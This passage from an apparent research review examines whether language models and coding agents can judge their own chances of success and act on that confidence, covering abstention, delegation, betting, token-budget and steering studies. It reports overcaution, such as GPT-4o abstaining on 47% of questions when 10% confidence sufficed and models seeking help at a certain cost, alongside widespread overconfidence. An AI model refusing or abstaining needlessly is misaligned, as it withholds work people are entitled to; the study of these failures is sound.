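Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared the reductions for successful and failed patches. GPT's estimates fell by nearly the same amount on both, 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones. Simple recalibration of GPT's ordinary reviews reduced ECE to 0.01, while the bug-finding prompt reduced it only to 0.30. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on successful patches and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The prompt may have given these two models real information about which patches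 had failed, although neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

One patch shows how the gain could arise. It added a field to a list of data that a library website retrieves, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the code further, noticed that a later function would still leave the field out, and gave the patch 25%, and it did fail. Bug-finding reviews averaged about 23 steps, compared with 13 for ordinary ones, and cost more than twice as much, so the extra checking may matter as much as the wording that prompted it.

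### Whether the assessor is the working agent

In this study, every estimate came from a separate instance of the working agent's underlying model. When this assessor gave an estimate after the work was done, it saw the patch but not the trajectory behind it, and it could not run tests. The results therefore show how well a model predicts the performance of another copy of itself, but not what the working agent would have said about its own progress.

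Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable of?*, asked the agents doing the tasks how likely they were to succeed. They first had models predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They turned off reasoning in models that have it, so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

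Barkan and colleagues then gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, with up to 70 tool calls for each. The agent estimated its chance of resolving the issue after every call and again after submitting its work. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first, because their confidence grew faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, and then fell below its starting value as they became confident about both. Several Sonnet models ranked their attempts much better when asked to reflect after submission. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident during the work, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

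The Sonnet agents became more confident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' assessors became less confident. A working agent can see its own plans and reasoning, which may make its approach seem more convincing. But the two studies also used different models, tasks and prompts, and Kaddour and colleagues told their assessors to consider signs of confusion. Having a working agent and a separate assessor rate the same runs would show how much the choice of rater affects confidence.

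### When confidence becomes informative

Agents can sometimes recognize failure well once they have finished. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on research questions that required web search or expert reasoning. Each agent reported its confidence with every tool call. The AUROC for predicting success from confidence averaged 0.85 at the last step, but was no higher than 0.60 halfway through. The agents were overconfident at both points. Their average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

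Li and colleagues attribute the poor early predictions to agents' later changes of direction. In one run, an agent looked for a former headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried searches on different parts of the question. It then combined the clues, found the right person and finished with 95% confidence. Its early doubts were about searches it later abandoned. Across the runs, confidence barely correlated with success before the last detected change of direction, but correlated moderately a few steps after it.

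On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line and change direction less often, AUROC for three of the models was already between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through. By the end it was between 0.79 and 0.87, well above the 0.51 to 0.58 in Kaddour and colleagues' reviews of finished patches. Agents can therefore sometimes judge their own success on coding tasks. The working agents may have judged better because they saw the results of their own commands, but the models and tasks also differed.

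An AUROC calculated across many tasks can also be high because a model distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates this from foresight about a particular run, and warns that the number of steps taken can also distort the score. One remedy is to compare repeated attempts at the same task. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, did this with 32 attempts per task by Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. They had models score the record of each attempt, then selected the attempt with the highest score. On a set of 100 command-line tasks, a random choice succeeded 42% of the time. Choosing by Qwen's own scores raised this to 54%, and task difficulty cannot explain the gain because the attempts being compared were at the same task. Scores from GLM-5.2, a much larger model, raised it to 65%. GLM was also a better judge than Qwen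 of attempts by the other two models in the study, one of which was GLM itself, so a judge's general ability seems to matter more than whether it is judging its own work. As in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the judge was a separate instance, and it did not see the working agent's private reasoning.

High confidence at the end of a run can also hide a mistake made much earlier. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) located the first error in runs of simulated household tasks. At that step, the Qwen and Llama models it tested both stated confidence above 0.84 in their action. In about six in ten of these runs, the agent later had no more work left than before the error, but fewer than one in ten succeeded, because undoing the damage had used up too many of the allowed steps.

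### Agents that can ask for clarification

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) found that agents were overconfident in tasks other than programming. The study tested five models on simulated shopping, household chores and copies of real websites. In extra versions of the shopping and household tasks, half the requests lacked a detail, such as a product's color, that the agent could ask for. Every model's stated confidence exceeded its actual success rate on every benchmark. For GPT-5.1, expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

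Matsnev concludes that agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking runs but not as probabilities. The results only partly support this. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1's final confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 on shopping tasks and 0.85 on household tasks, but 0.42 on the website tasks, slightly worse than guessing.

Even a high AUROC may have little to do with confidence. One of Matsnev's scores, based on the product of the confidences from every step, reached an AUROC of 0.91 on the household tasks. It still reached 0.92 when Matsnev replaced the confidences with random numbers. Failed runs took more steps, so the score mostly reflected the length of the run, which a harness could have measured without asking the model anything.

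Asking for these ratings may also affect how well agents perform the tasks. Average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.8% when the agent could see its earlier ratings, and to 27.0% when it also had to rate how completely the user had specified the request. Matsnev attributes the decline to reasoning used for self-assessment, but differences this small could easily be due to chance, because the agents attempted each task only once per prompt.

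Researchers often can't test whether a conclusion from data analysis is right, but they can check whether it would hold up if someone repeated the analysis. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read completed analyses and estimated how often a repeat with slightly different choices would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual frequency at 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and at 0.18 when they did not.

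### Results from newer models

Newer models are still overconfident. Suvarna and colleagues asked three models to estimate their chance of success from the task description alone. On a set of 100 command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, compared with 22 for the small model Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. For one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

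GLM's smaller gap may reflect its higher success rate rather than more accurate self-assessment. GLM succeeded on about 73% of attempts, so its average estimate could be at most 27 points too high. Tmax succeeded on 55%, so its estimate could be up to 45 points too high. Both models' errors were about half the maximum possible. A model's overconfidence can therefore shrink as the model improves, even if it keeps predicting success.

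*OWE-Bench* (November 2026) tested more recent models on long engineering tasks. Agents could test their work on some cases, but their final score came from hidden ones. After each run, the same model read the log and forecast that score. Every model's average forecast was too high, by between 13 points for Beam 1.0 and 40 for Gemini 4 Argon, although the prompt pointed out the difference between the two sets of cases. Where the hidden cases were designed to differ from the visible ones, the models predicted only 27% of the actual drop in score. These forecasts came from a separate call to the model, so they too show how the model judges a record, not what the agent expected while working.

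### Why these studies say little about control

Most of these experiments compare an estimate with an outcome, so they measure monitoring. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the working agent never saw the estimate, so it couldn't act on it. Suvarna and colleagues also collected their forecasts separately from the attempts. An agent that expects to succeed and continues until it fails has a monitoring gap, but its decision to continue was consistent with its estimate. Even trying again after a low estimate isn't necessarily a control gap, because failure on a benchmark usually carries no penalty for the agent.

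Good control can also make monitoring look worse. If an agent changes its approach whenever its confidence drops, some of the runs it doubted will succeed, so its early doubts will predict failure poorly. Li and colleagues observed agents changing course, and lower confidence may have been the cause, but they did not test this.

Matsnev's study did connect a rating to an action. One prompt required the agent to ask for clarification whenever it rated the missing information in a request at 0.5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. This generally improved the agents' decisions about when to ask. But because the prompt included this rule, the experiment doesn't show whether agents would use the rating without it.

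Barkan and colleagues tested control more directly by offering models a series of nine contracts for short programming tasks. A correct solution earned one dollar and a wrong one cost a dollar. Half the tasks were ones that every model could solve and half were ones that none could, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It learned the result of each contract it accepted.

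The models' choices closely followed their stated probabilities. For each amount of money a model had earned so far, a single confidence threshold reproduced nearly all its decisions. But because the probabilities were too high, the models accepted contracts they should have declined and earned less than they could have, which suggests a gap in monitoring. Some models improved with experience. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose even though its AUROC did not. A fairly small drop in its stated probabilities made it decline many more contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and kept earning about zero.

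Barkan and colleagues describe these decisions as approximately rational, meaning that they fit a model of someone maximizing expected utility. They calculated the utility u of having w dollars from the threshold p, at which accepting and declining should be equally attractive:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Rearranging this gives:

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

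The evidence for the models' rationality is how consistently they kept to their thresholds. A utility that rises with money is not evidence by itself, because this calculation produces one for any threshold between 0 and 1. A threshold above 0.5 makes each additional dollar worth less than the one before, which is why the models appear risk-averse.

That consistency doesn't show that confidence caused the choices. The model wrote its probability and its decision in a single reply, so the difficulty of the task could have influenced both, or a model already inclined to accept might have stated a probability that fit that decision. Researchers could separate these possibilities with an experiment like Metcalfe and Finn's that changes a model's confidence but not its ability.

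## Tests of whether confidence changes what a model chooses

Barkan and colleagues asked models to state their confidence along with each choice. Researchers who study animals can't collect such ratings, so they let the animal decline a trial and check whether it declines the ones it would probably fail. The same method tests whether a language model's assessment affects its choice, without relying on what the model writes about itself.

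### Handing questions to a teammate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested whether confidence changes what a model chooses, using 17 models. Each model first answered factual and graduate-level science questions, which established the ones it could get right. In the Delegate Game, it then read a record of 50 other questions that showed how often a simulated teammate had been correct. For each new question, it could answer or pass the question to the teammate. Stating a confidence level earned no points. The goal was to maximize the team's correct answers, so a model lost a point if it answered a question that only the teammate would have got right, or passed one that only the model would have got right.

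A model could do fairly well by delegating questions that look hard for anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, question length, human difficulty ratings and, where possible, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation between a model's earlier success on a question and its choice to answer it did not exceed 0.3 for any model on any of the four question sets. Newer models tended to do better.

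A low correlation could mean that the model's confidence is a poor guide to correctness or that the model makes little use of it. In models whose answer probabilities are available, those probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Ackerman therefore also compared the choices with the entropy of the answer probabilities, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one option and high when it is spread over several. This comparison doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model, so some models seem to act partly on an internal signal of uncertainty.

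Several things weakened the link between confidence and delegation. Some models, especially OpenAI's, hardly delegated even when the record showed that their teammate was always right. Others relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more often when a factual question asked for a number, although they did better than average on those questions. The models' confidence may also have shifted, because they changed their earlier answers on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer themselves.

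The team's score equals the model's own accuracy if the model always answers, and the teammate's accuracy if it always delegates. A model can beat both only by choosing well which questions to delegate. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the only model to do so, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Most models scored well below the better of the two fixed policies.

Ackerman's second test, the Second Chance Game, examines whether a model can work out what it would answer and then avoid giving that answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, learns that its answer was wrong but not what the answer was, and has to give a different one. Since any new prompt can change an answer, Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model learned only that its earlier response had been lost. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often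 as they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, the extra changes did not fit simpler explanations such as guessing at random or picking an implausible option. Those models were not the best at delegating, so predicting one's own answer and judging whether it is right may be separate abilities.

### Keeping, withdrawing and betting

Cacioli's battery adapts Koriat and Goldsmith's method of letting people withhold answers. It has 524 items in six areas: learning, metacognition, social cognition, attention, executive function and regulation of effort before answering. In the first five areas, a model answers a question, such as whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. It then decides whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet that the answer is right. To measure how closely these decisions tracked accuracy, Cacioli subtracted the withdrawal rate for right answers from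 the rate for wrong ones.

The 20 models showed three broad patterns. Five, including four Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, although it got every question right in four of the areas. Eight models withdrew wrong answers noticeably more often than right ones, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an average difference of 39 points. Moving the cutoffs between the groups by five points would reclassify 9 or 10 of the 20 models. Many models also changed pattern from one area to another. For example, Sonnet's difference was 8 points in learning and 93 in executive function.

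Cacioli considers blanket confidence consistent with monitoring that doesn't influence control, though it could also mean that the model isn't monitoring at all. The keep and bet decisions didn't affect the score, so a model lost nothing by keeping and betting on every answer. The clearest failures came on six trick questions about invented words, where 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong but kept and bet on every answer. Their choices were consistent with high confidence, so the fault is most likely in the monitoring.

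In the sixth area, the choice did affect the score. A model could answer directly for full credit if right, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Cacioli compared how often each model answered directly with how well its withdrawals tracked accuracy in the other areas. The correlation was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.57. With only 20 models, this is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one, and the rank correlation was slightly negative (−0.14). Cacioli therefore puts more weight on individual cases. Sonnet, for example, withdrew wrong answers selectively in the other areas but answered 98.6% of the questions in the sixth directly, which on this reading means that it monitors its answers but doesn't regulate its effort.

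The payoffs could explain why Sonnet answered directly so often. A direct answer's expected score is the probability that it is right, while a hint earns at most half a point, so any model that is more than 50% sure should answer directly. Sonnet scored 0.91 out of 1, so about nine in ten of its direct answers must have been right. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Cacioli presents as a model that both monitors and regulates, asked for hints on 13.9% of the questions and scored 0.80. Haiku may have needed the hints more, but Sonnet's high rate of direct answers is not evidence of a control gap.

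### Raising the cost of a mistake

To show that a model should have abstained, an experiment needs explicit stakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, created a test called RiskEval in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining earns 0. If a model's confidence is c, the average gain from answering is

c × 1 − (1 − c) × L = c(1 + L) − L

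The expected score from answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, c, is greater than L ÷ (1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Penalties of 1 and 10 give thresholds of 50% and 91%, the same as in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment. The threshold is about 83% for a penalty of 5 and 99% for a penalty of 100. A model that is 85% sure can expect to gain 0.10 points by answering when the penalty is 5, but to lose 0.65 points when it is 10.

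Wang, Zhou and colleagues gave ten models questions from three benchmarks: school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and the much harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The prompt asked for either an answer with a confidence level or an abstention. It stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which went as high as 100, but not the confidence threshold for abstaining. As the penalty rose, the models' confidence and accuracy stayed about the same, and their rate of abstention stayed low. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

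The table gives results for two of the models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The last two columns compare the score each model earned with the score it would have earned by applying the threshold to its stated confidence. Both scores are in points per question divided by 1 + L, and always abstaining would score 0.

| Model and questions | Average confidence | ECE | Choices that fit the rule | Actual score | Score under the rule |
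|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, GPQA | 0.86 | 0.09 | 16% | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, GPQA | 0.89 | 0.13 | 24% | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini, HLE | 0.67 | 0.58 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, HLE | 0.85 | 0.74 | 18% | −0.80 | −0.12 |

The GPQA results are the better evidence of poor control. GPT-5-mini's confidence was fairly well calibrated and usually too low to justify answering at these penalties, but the model answered anyway. On HLE, monitoring failed as well. All ten models were often highly confident in wrong answers, so even under the rule they would have scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining every time.

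On GPQA, the rule raised scores to about zero, which a model could also have reached by never answering. Most of the gain thus came from abstaining more, so the higher scores don't show that the models' confidence was useful for choosing which questions to answer. The rule can also lower scores when confidence is too low. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano was right more often than its stated confidence implied, and applying the rule across all penalties would have lowered its score slightly.

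A model's stated confidence may also differ from the assessment that guides its choices. Wang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal estimate might fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does, and *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence partly reflects readiness to commit to an answer.

### Separating the threshold from the confidence

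Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, avoided this doubt by supplying the probability. The study tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, the model saw one of its own answers, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and a scoring rule under which it should give the answer only if that probability exceeded a threshold. The model only had to compare two numbers, not judge its own knowledge. Moon's measure of responsiveness is 1 for a model that switches from withholding to answering exactly at the threshold, about 0.2 for one that responds gradually, and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The models averaged 0.04, which is a failure of control regardless of how good their monitoring is.

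High abstention rates can hide the same failure. When Moon added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", average abstention rose from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one point, when it should have increased it. Someone testing only one threshold could have mistaken the effect of the wording for caution.

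Larger models seem to respond more to the threshold, though imperfectly. Moon cites earlier work in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Models can also be too cautious. In another experiment Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when it needed only 10% confidence to answer. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports a related error, in which models ask for help that is certain to lower their score.

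These findings appear to conflict with those of Barkan and colleagues, whose models made choices that closely followed their stated confidence. But the stakes of their contracts never changed, so a model could use the same confidence threshold throughout and look approximately rational. RiskEval and Moon's tests changed the stakes, so a model had to adjust its threshold to choose well. Koriat and Goldsmith's students did this when the penalty rose from one shekel to ten, but many language models did not. A model can therefore act on its confidence yet adjust its threshold too little when the stakes change. Barkan and colleagues' models also decided before attempting a task, while RiskEval's models could work out an answer first, which may have made them less likely to discard it.

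Training can change how a model responds to risk. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that frontier models largely ignored penalties stated in a prompt, then trained models with rewards that penalized wrong answers. Different penalties produced different levels of caution. Models trained for one fixed penalty outperformed a single model that had to adapt to whatever penalty it was given, so training in a fixed level of caution seems easier than teaching a model to adjust it.

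In *MetaLoop*, Petrova, Burden and Wynne gave seven tasks to 12 frontier models and 460 people. Most of the models produced usable confidence signals but did not act on them appropriately, and only one combined good calibration with rational betting. People also showed a gap between monitoring and control, but they tended to be too loss-averse, while the models were overconfident.

### Choosing problems under a token budget

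Agents also have to decide how much effort to put into a task. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) tested whether models can plan this in advance. They first had each model attempt every problem separately and recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens (the units of text a model produces) it used. They then gave the model sets of about 30 problems in mathematics, science, programming or other expert subjects, with a token budget for each set. In the main test, the budget was half the tokens the model had used to attempt the whole set. The model saw the problems and the budget but not its earlier results. It had to submit one plan listing which problems to attempt, in what order and with how many tokens each.

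Every problem was worth one point. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta compared each plan with a random order and with an ideal plan, which takes the problems the model had solved and starts with the cheapest:

efficiency = (plan's score − random score) ÷ (ideal score − random score)

If a random order earned 6 points and the ideal plan 11, a plan that earned 7 would have an efficiency of 0.2. A plan worse than random has a negative efficiency.

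They used the recorded attempts to score each plan in two ways. When the token amounts were advisory, each problem used as many tokens as it had originally taken, until the budget ran out. When the amounts were binding, a problem earned nothing if its allocation was below the number of tokens it had originally taken. Across 20 models, ten of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, average efficiency was 0.10 with advisory amounts and −0.60 with binding amounts.

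The large drop occurs mainly because the models underestimate how many tokens problems need. They gave 80% of their chosen problems too few tokens, typically about a quarter of what those problems had needed. Dividing the budget equally among the chosen problems would have recovered 57% of the difference between the two scores. The errors persisted in sets containing only problems the model had already solved, so attempts at impossible problems can't explain them.

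This is less clearly a failure of control. The prompt asked models to estimate the tokens needed to solve each problem, but did not warn them that they would forfeit a problem if their estimate was too low. A model that had been given this rule might have chosen fewer problems and added a margin to its estimates. The binding score is therefore better evidence that models misjudge how many tokens they need, which is a monitoring gap. In a follow-up test, three models attempted the problems again with an instruction to stay within their own estimates. They did so on only 37%, 16% and 6% of problems. Estimates that were far too low could explain much of this, but the models may also have been unable to limit the length of their work.

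The advisory score depends only on which problems a model chose and in what order, and it was only slightly better than random. Models had originally solved about 40% of the problems that their plans reached, compared with about a quarter of those they left out. But they also listed many problems that the budget could not cover, and about a quarter of all the problems were on a plan but never reached. The models may have misjudged how hard the problems were and how much of the budget each would use, or they may have judged this well but failed to use those judgments when planning. TRIAGE did not collect the separate confidence ratings needed to distinguish the two.

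Al Nazi and Roy Dipta also mixed in science questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. Without extended reasoning, the ten models tested in both modes left 26% of these questions out of their plans, and with it they left out 47%. Extended reasoning did not consistently improve planning on ordinary problems, even though it generally raised accuracy.

### How far the results apply to agents

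These tests make control easier to study because they fix the options and usually the payoffs. An agent rarely has to choose only between answering and abstaining. It can also run a test, look for more information or repair its work, which changes what it should do when its confidence is low.

Suppose an agent is 85% sure that its code works, and that submitting it earns 1 point if it works and loses 10 if it doesn't. Submitting immediately would lose 0.65 points on average, so under RiskEval's rule the agent should abstain. But suppose it can also run a fully reliable test, for a deduction of 0.1 points, and submit only if the code passes. It would then submit working code 85% of the time and gain 0.75 points on average after the deduction. In general, if c is the agent's confidence and L is the penalty for submitting code that fails, such a test is better than submitting immediately if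 the deduction is less than (1 − c) × L, and better than abstaining if the deduction is less than c. An agent that keeps working despite low confidence may therefore be acting sensibly.

The Delegate Game is closer to agent work, since an agent can hand part of a task to another agent or ask a person for help. But the game's prompt includes the teammate's accuracy, whereas a working agent may have to find out how reliable its helper is. Agents also get feedback that question-answering models don't, such as failed tests and error messages. They can use it to correct a bad initial judgment, which should make monitoring easier, but agents are still overconfident on software tasks.

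TRIAGE comes closest to testing an agent's decisions about effort, but the model must finalize its plan before starting work. In a small trial, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta let three models revise their plans after each mathematics problem. Two earned more points than with a fixed plan, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fell from 7.5 to 6. The revisions used about three times as many tokens as solving the problems, and the researchers did not count those tokens against the budget. If an agent's planning did count against its budget, frequent self-assessment could use more tokens than it saves.

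Unlike these choice experiments, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) changes a model's confidence directly by intervening on its internal state.

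## Experiments on the internal states behind confidence

A model's stated confidence can match its choices without causing them. Researchers with access to a model's internals can test for a causal link by changing the confidence and checking whether the choices change. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the model's answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it through steering. They add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs, and check whether its behavior changes.

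### Confidence and the decision to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a four-phase experiment on GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B. They asked each model factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question had four possible answers, and the models were told to reply with only the number of an option.

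In the first phase, the model could not abstain, so a decision to abstain could not influence its measured confidence. The main measure was the probability the model gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on 1,000 separate questions. In a separate request, the model saw its answer again and rated how likely it was to be correct on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75 compared with 0.53 to 0.60.

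In the second phase, the models saw the same 1,000 questions with a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions and got 69% of the rest right, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. To find the confidence at which a model switches from abstaining to answering, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve of this form, with an added term for the question's difficulty:

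probability of abstaining = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b × confidence − a))

The model's implied threshold is the confidence at which the probability of abstaining is one half, which equals a ÷ b. For GPT-4o, the estimated threshold is about 77% when the curve includes other predictors and 56% when confidence is the only predictor (a = 2.75, b = 4.87). Abstention fell as confidence rose in both versions.

Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or the availability of related text on Wikipedia, with about ten times the effect of any of them. But a curve based on confidence alone had a fit of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so confidence left much of the variation in abstention unexplained.

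In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues changed confidence directly. This required access to activations, so they used Gemma. They selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could have abstained. On the high-confidence half, it had given its answer a much higher probability than abstaining, and on the low-confidence half the difference was small. They subtracted the average activations on the low-confidence questions from the average on the high-confidence ones. Adding the resulting vector to Gemma's activations should raise its confidence, and subtracting the vector should lower it.

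Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of 500 new questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Of the questions it answered, Gemma got 59% right with the strongest steering toward low confidence and 54% right with the strongest steering toward high confidence.

Steering could have changed Gemma's confidence or the amount of confidence it needed before answering. A mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible routes, attributed 67% of the effect to the shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule for acting on it. These shares need not add up to 100% because they come from a nonlinear model.

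The mediation result is weaker evidence than the steering result. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than its best answer. The analysis measured the shift in confidence as the change in the difference between those two probabilities, so finding that this shift explains most of the effect comes close to restating how Gemma picks an option. The steering vector has a related weakness. To capture confidence as the model uses it during the decision, Kumaran and colleagues built the vector from questions that differed in how probable abstaining was. It may therefore partly encode "choose option 5" and not only confidence.

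The fourth phase varied the rule for abstaining without manipulating confidence. The prompt told the model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right and to abstain if the estimate fell below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. The last column of the table shows the instructed threshold at which a model with 80% confidence would be equally likely to answer or abstain. This threshold would be 80% for a model that followed the instruction exactly.

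| Model | Abstained in second phase | Implied threshold | Even odds at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 54% |

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, unlike the small models in Moon's tests, whose abstention hardly changed. But the four models followed the rule loosely. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o would abstain about half the time even when the instructions required only 46% confidence to answer. Confidence from the first phase still predicted abstention in this phase, which supports the idea that a model forms its confidence and then applies a threshold to it.

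### Limits of the abstention experiment

This is the strongest evidence that confidence can govern what a language model does, but it comes from a narrow setting. The models were older, the questions were multiple choice, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Kumaran and colleagues steered only one model, and they note that steering may not work as well when uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning, as it is in most agent work.

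The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. Such a low rate makes a threshold hard to estimate, but it may also mean that confidence has little influence on the model's choices. The finding may therefore hold only for models that abstain more often.

The prompt's wording also affected the results. With the original wording, Gemma barely responded to the instructed thresholds. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma always abstain at a threshold of 100%. This shows that Gemma can follow such a rule, but not that it usually does.

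### Confidence as readiness to commit

The models' verbal ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than their answer probabilities did, but adding the ratings improved predictions of abstention in all four models. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) examined what such ratings measure. It tested eight models, including four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Each model answered questions and rated its confidence without being told about a later decision. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain.

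Verbal confidence predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The difference was about as large in reasoning models as in non-reasoning models. In the non-reasoning models, answer probabilities predicted commitment and correctness about equally well, with an average difference of 0.015.

A difference like this can arise even when confidence is a perfectly calibrated estimate of correctness. Suppose an agent states 60% confidence on five tasks and succeeds at three, and states 20% on five others and succeeds at one. It submits its work only when its confidence is above 50%. Its confidence then predicts submission with an AUROC of 1 but success with an AUROC of only 0.71. When confidence determines a decision, it will predict that decision better than it predicts an uncertain outcome.

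Kumaran therefore looked at the part of verbal confidence that answer probabilities could not predict. In the non-reasoning models, this remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUROC 0.49). Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence reflects more than evidence about the answer, and interprets this additional part as readiness to commit, the model's disposition to stand behind its answer.

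Measurements of Gemma 4 31B's activations fit this account. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model gathers information about its confidence at the token just after its answer and retrieves it later when asked for a rating. Kumaran trained probes on the activations at that position, before the model had seen any prompt about abstaining. A probe for whether the model would later abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, while one for correctness reached 0.66. The same kinds of probe at the end of the question, before the model had answered, reached only 0.68 and 0.53, respectively. The state that predicts the decision to abstain or not therefore forms mostly after the model has produced an answer.

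Kumaran then used steering to test whether this state affects the decision to abstain. The experiment used one vector built from answers with high and low verbal confidence and another built from answers with high and low answer probabilities, with the overlap between them removed. Steering toward low verbal confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained anyway. The answer-probability vector also changed abstention. Both vectors came from activations recorded before abstaining was an option, so they avoid the main weakness of the vector in the earlier experiment.

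These results don't fully separate readiness to commit from poor judgment. A model might commit to answers because it overrates those that merely sound plausible. The errors in its confidence would then predict commitment without predicting correctness, just as Kumaran's remainder did, but verbal confidence would still be an estimate of correctness, though a flawed one. Kumaran's claim leaves room for verbal confidence to contain some information about correctness. It predicted correctness better than chance overall, and better than the answer probabilities did in four of seven comparisons with reasoning models.

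On either reading, a high rating predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right, which complicates the use of verbal confidence as a measure of monitoring. Researchers usually infer that an agent misjudged a patch when it states 80% confidence and the patch fails, but that inference doesn't hold if the number reflects readiness to submit rather than a judgment of the patch. Readiness to commit could also explain why, in RiskEval, neither stated confidence nor the abstention rate changed much as penalties rose. Both would stay the same if they depended on a state that the penalty did not affect.

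### Reporting and changing activations

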